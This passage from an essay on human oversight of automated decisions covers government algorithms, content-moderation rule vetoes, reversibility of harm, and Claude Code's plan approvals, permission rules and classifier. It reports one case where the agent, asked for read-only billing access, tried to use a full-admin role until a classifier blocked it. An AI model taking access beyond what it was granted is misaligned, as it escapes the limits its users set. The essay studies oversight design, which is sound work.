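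A caseworker who overruled one of that system's decisions would have helped one family but left the faulty rule in place for the next. Citron therefore proposed checks on both the system and individual decisions. Agencies would test their systems, publish the code and record the rules and facts behind each decision. Officials who hold hearings would explain in detail why they relied on a computer's result.

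In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasise that officials have discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining "meaningful" precisely. Green found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies expect of them. In London, for example, police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

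Green proposes that the main safeguard should be oversight of the choice to use an algorithm, rather than oversight of single decisions. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that any human review it plans will work. The public would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the system. An agency that wanted to rely on caseworkers to catch errors would therefore have to measure beforehand whether they do.

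The online world can apply the same idea at several levels.

| What a reviewer can refuse | What the refusal stops | What the reviewer has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| One removal | 1 decision | what happened in that conversation |
| A new rule that would remove 5,000 messages a day | 5,000 decisions a day | how often the rule is wrong, and about whom |
| A new version of the machine | all the new version's decisions | whether it is better than the old one |
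| The whole system | every decision until it restarts | whether something has gone badly wrong |

Suppose the new rule would be wrong in 10% of its removals. Before it takes effect, reviewers check 120 old messages that it would have removed, which takes ten hours at five minutes each. They find about 12 mistakes, so they can estimate that the error rate is between 5% and 15%. If they refuse the rule, they prevent 500 wrong removals a day. If they had instead spent the ten hours checking the rule's removals one at a time, at half a minute each, they would have seen 120 errors and caught 72 of them, and they would have had to repeat the work each day.

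Refusing the rule also leaves up 4,500 messages a day that deserved removal. A veto over rules is as blunt as a veto over a batch of bans. But because proposals are few and nothing has happened yet, the rule's author can narrow it and try again, much as American government lawyers revise their draft applications to the surveillance court. Reviewers can therefore use a veto to get a rule changed, almost as if they could amend it themselves.

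Refusing a new version of the machine is even less disruptive, because the old one is still running. Reviewers can give both versions the same cases and refuse the new one if it does worse for any group they care about, even if it does better on average.

A general stop has no such fallback. The machine makes about 41,700 decisions an hour, 417 of them wrong. If holding every message for an hour cost the company €50,000 and each error did €50 of harm, a stop would be worthwhile only if the error rate were above 2.4%.

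Sometimes a rule can remove the need for judgement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving driverless cars that can't deal safely with cyclists their own lanes, so that they never meet one. The online world could likewise forbid private chat between children and adults they don't know. That would spare the reviewers 83 hours of checking a day, though it would also end some harmless conversations.

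### People refuse plans more often than single steps

Claude Code, a programming agent, can ask users to approve a plan before it starts work, as well as individual actions. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual permission requests. This looks like strong support for moving the veto to an earlier, less frequent decision.

But plans differ from permission requests in more than frequency. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, while a request may show a line of code that the user can't easily read. Refusing a plan wastes little effort because nothing has been built yet, whereas refusing a request interrupts a half-finished job. People also often reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because they see a danger. Nobody knows how many of the plans or requests deserved refusal, so neither percentage measures how reliably people catch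 bad ones. A fair comparison would require hiding a dangerous step in some plans, as Anthropic's trial did with single commands.

Approving a good plan also doesn't guarantee that each step will be good. Someone at Anthropic asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. A person reading a plan to "set up billing access" would have had no reason to object. The automated classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the command.

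The same objection applies to rules. "Remove threats of violence" is a good rule, but a machine that misclassifies a joke as a threat will misapply it. Rejecting or rewriting the rule wouldn't fix that error. In Colorado, the policy was sound but the code was faulty. Reviewers who approve a rule just by reading it would have missed both faults. They have to check how the system applies the rule to real cases, and keep sampling after it takes effect.

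### Rule-makers wave things through too

People who approve rules can be as careless as people who approve cases. Claude Code lets its users write permission rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking. In June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule that allowed any command at all. Another 43% had allowed the agent to run an interpreter such as Python. That permission is broader than it sounds, because a Python program can delete files or send them anywhere, and Anthropic considers such rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything. Only 49.5% of users had written any permission rule by hand, so nearly all of those who did had given up most of their veto.

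Some of them surely knew what they were doing and were tired of being interrupted. Others probably approved Python because the agent kept asking to use it. Either way, allowing the interpreter is a worse mistake than carelessly approving one command, because the user never sees the dangerous commands run through it. Even at their most tired, the testers in the permission trial still refused about one dangerous command in 20.

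Anthropic's automatic mode ignores these broad rules while it is on, which in effect limits the rules users can make. Its classifier is also designed never to approve a short list of actions, such as sending a company's secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions must leave automatic mode or run the command personally. This small obstacle makes it harder to give permission out of habit.

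Public approval of the kind Green wants could also become automatic. If an agency submits 40 justifications a year, few people may read them, and a council that depends on the agency for its information would be much like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. But the workload is far more manageable than judging every case, since 40 documents a year leave more than a week for each. A campaign group or journalist who finds a serious flaw in one of them can protect everyone the system would have judged. A private company doesn't need the public's consent, so the online world would need a regulator or an elected panel of players to give approval instead.

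### Delay and the power to undo

Anyone who vetoes a rule after it has taken effect stops its future mistakes and has to repair the past ones. How much harm is left depends on how many wrong decisions the rule causes each day (*n*), how many days pass before someone stops it (*t*), how much harm each decision does (*L*) and what share of that harm nobody can undo (*u*):

*n* × *t* × *L* × *u*

Suppose a faulty rule causes 30 wrongful bans a day, each ban does €50 of harm, and the company notices after ten days. The bans have then done €15,000 of harm. If restoring the accounts undoes 95% of it, €750 remains. If the rule had instead published 30 players' private messages a day, with the same harm for each, none of the €15,000 could be undone. A late veto is therefore nearly as good as an early one when the harm can be reversed, but almost useless to people already harmed when it can't.

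Operators can grade decisions by the harm they could cause to determine which ones a person must approve first. When Anthropic grades harm in coding sessions, it puts changes the user can fully reverse at the bottom of its scale and the leak of a company's entire source code at the top. Decisions near the bottom can go ahead under a rule that someone reviews later, while those near the top need a check before they take effect.

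Operators can also make decisions more reversible. The online world could hold each permanent ban for 24 hours and block only the player's chat in the meantime. Players could then explain themselves before they lost an account or an income. The drawback is that a real cheat can play for another day. A company that deletes a banned player's purchases at once weakens its own appeals process, whatever powers it gives the people who hear the appeals.

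An air strike cannot be undone. A commander can shorten *t* by reviewing the first strikes before ordering more, which protects people who would have been hit later. But a veto can protect the people in the first building only if it comes before the bomb falls, from someone who has current information about the building and enough time to read it.
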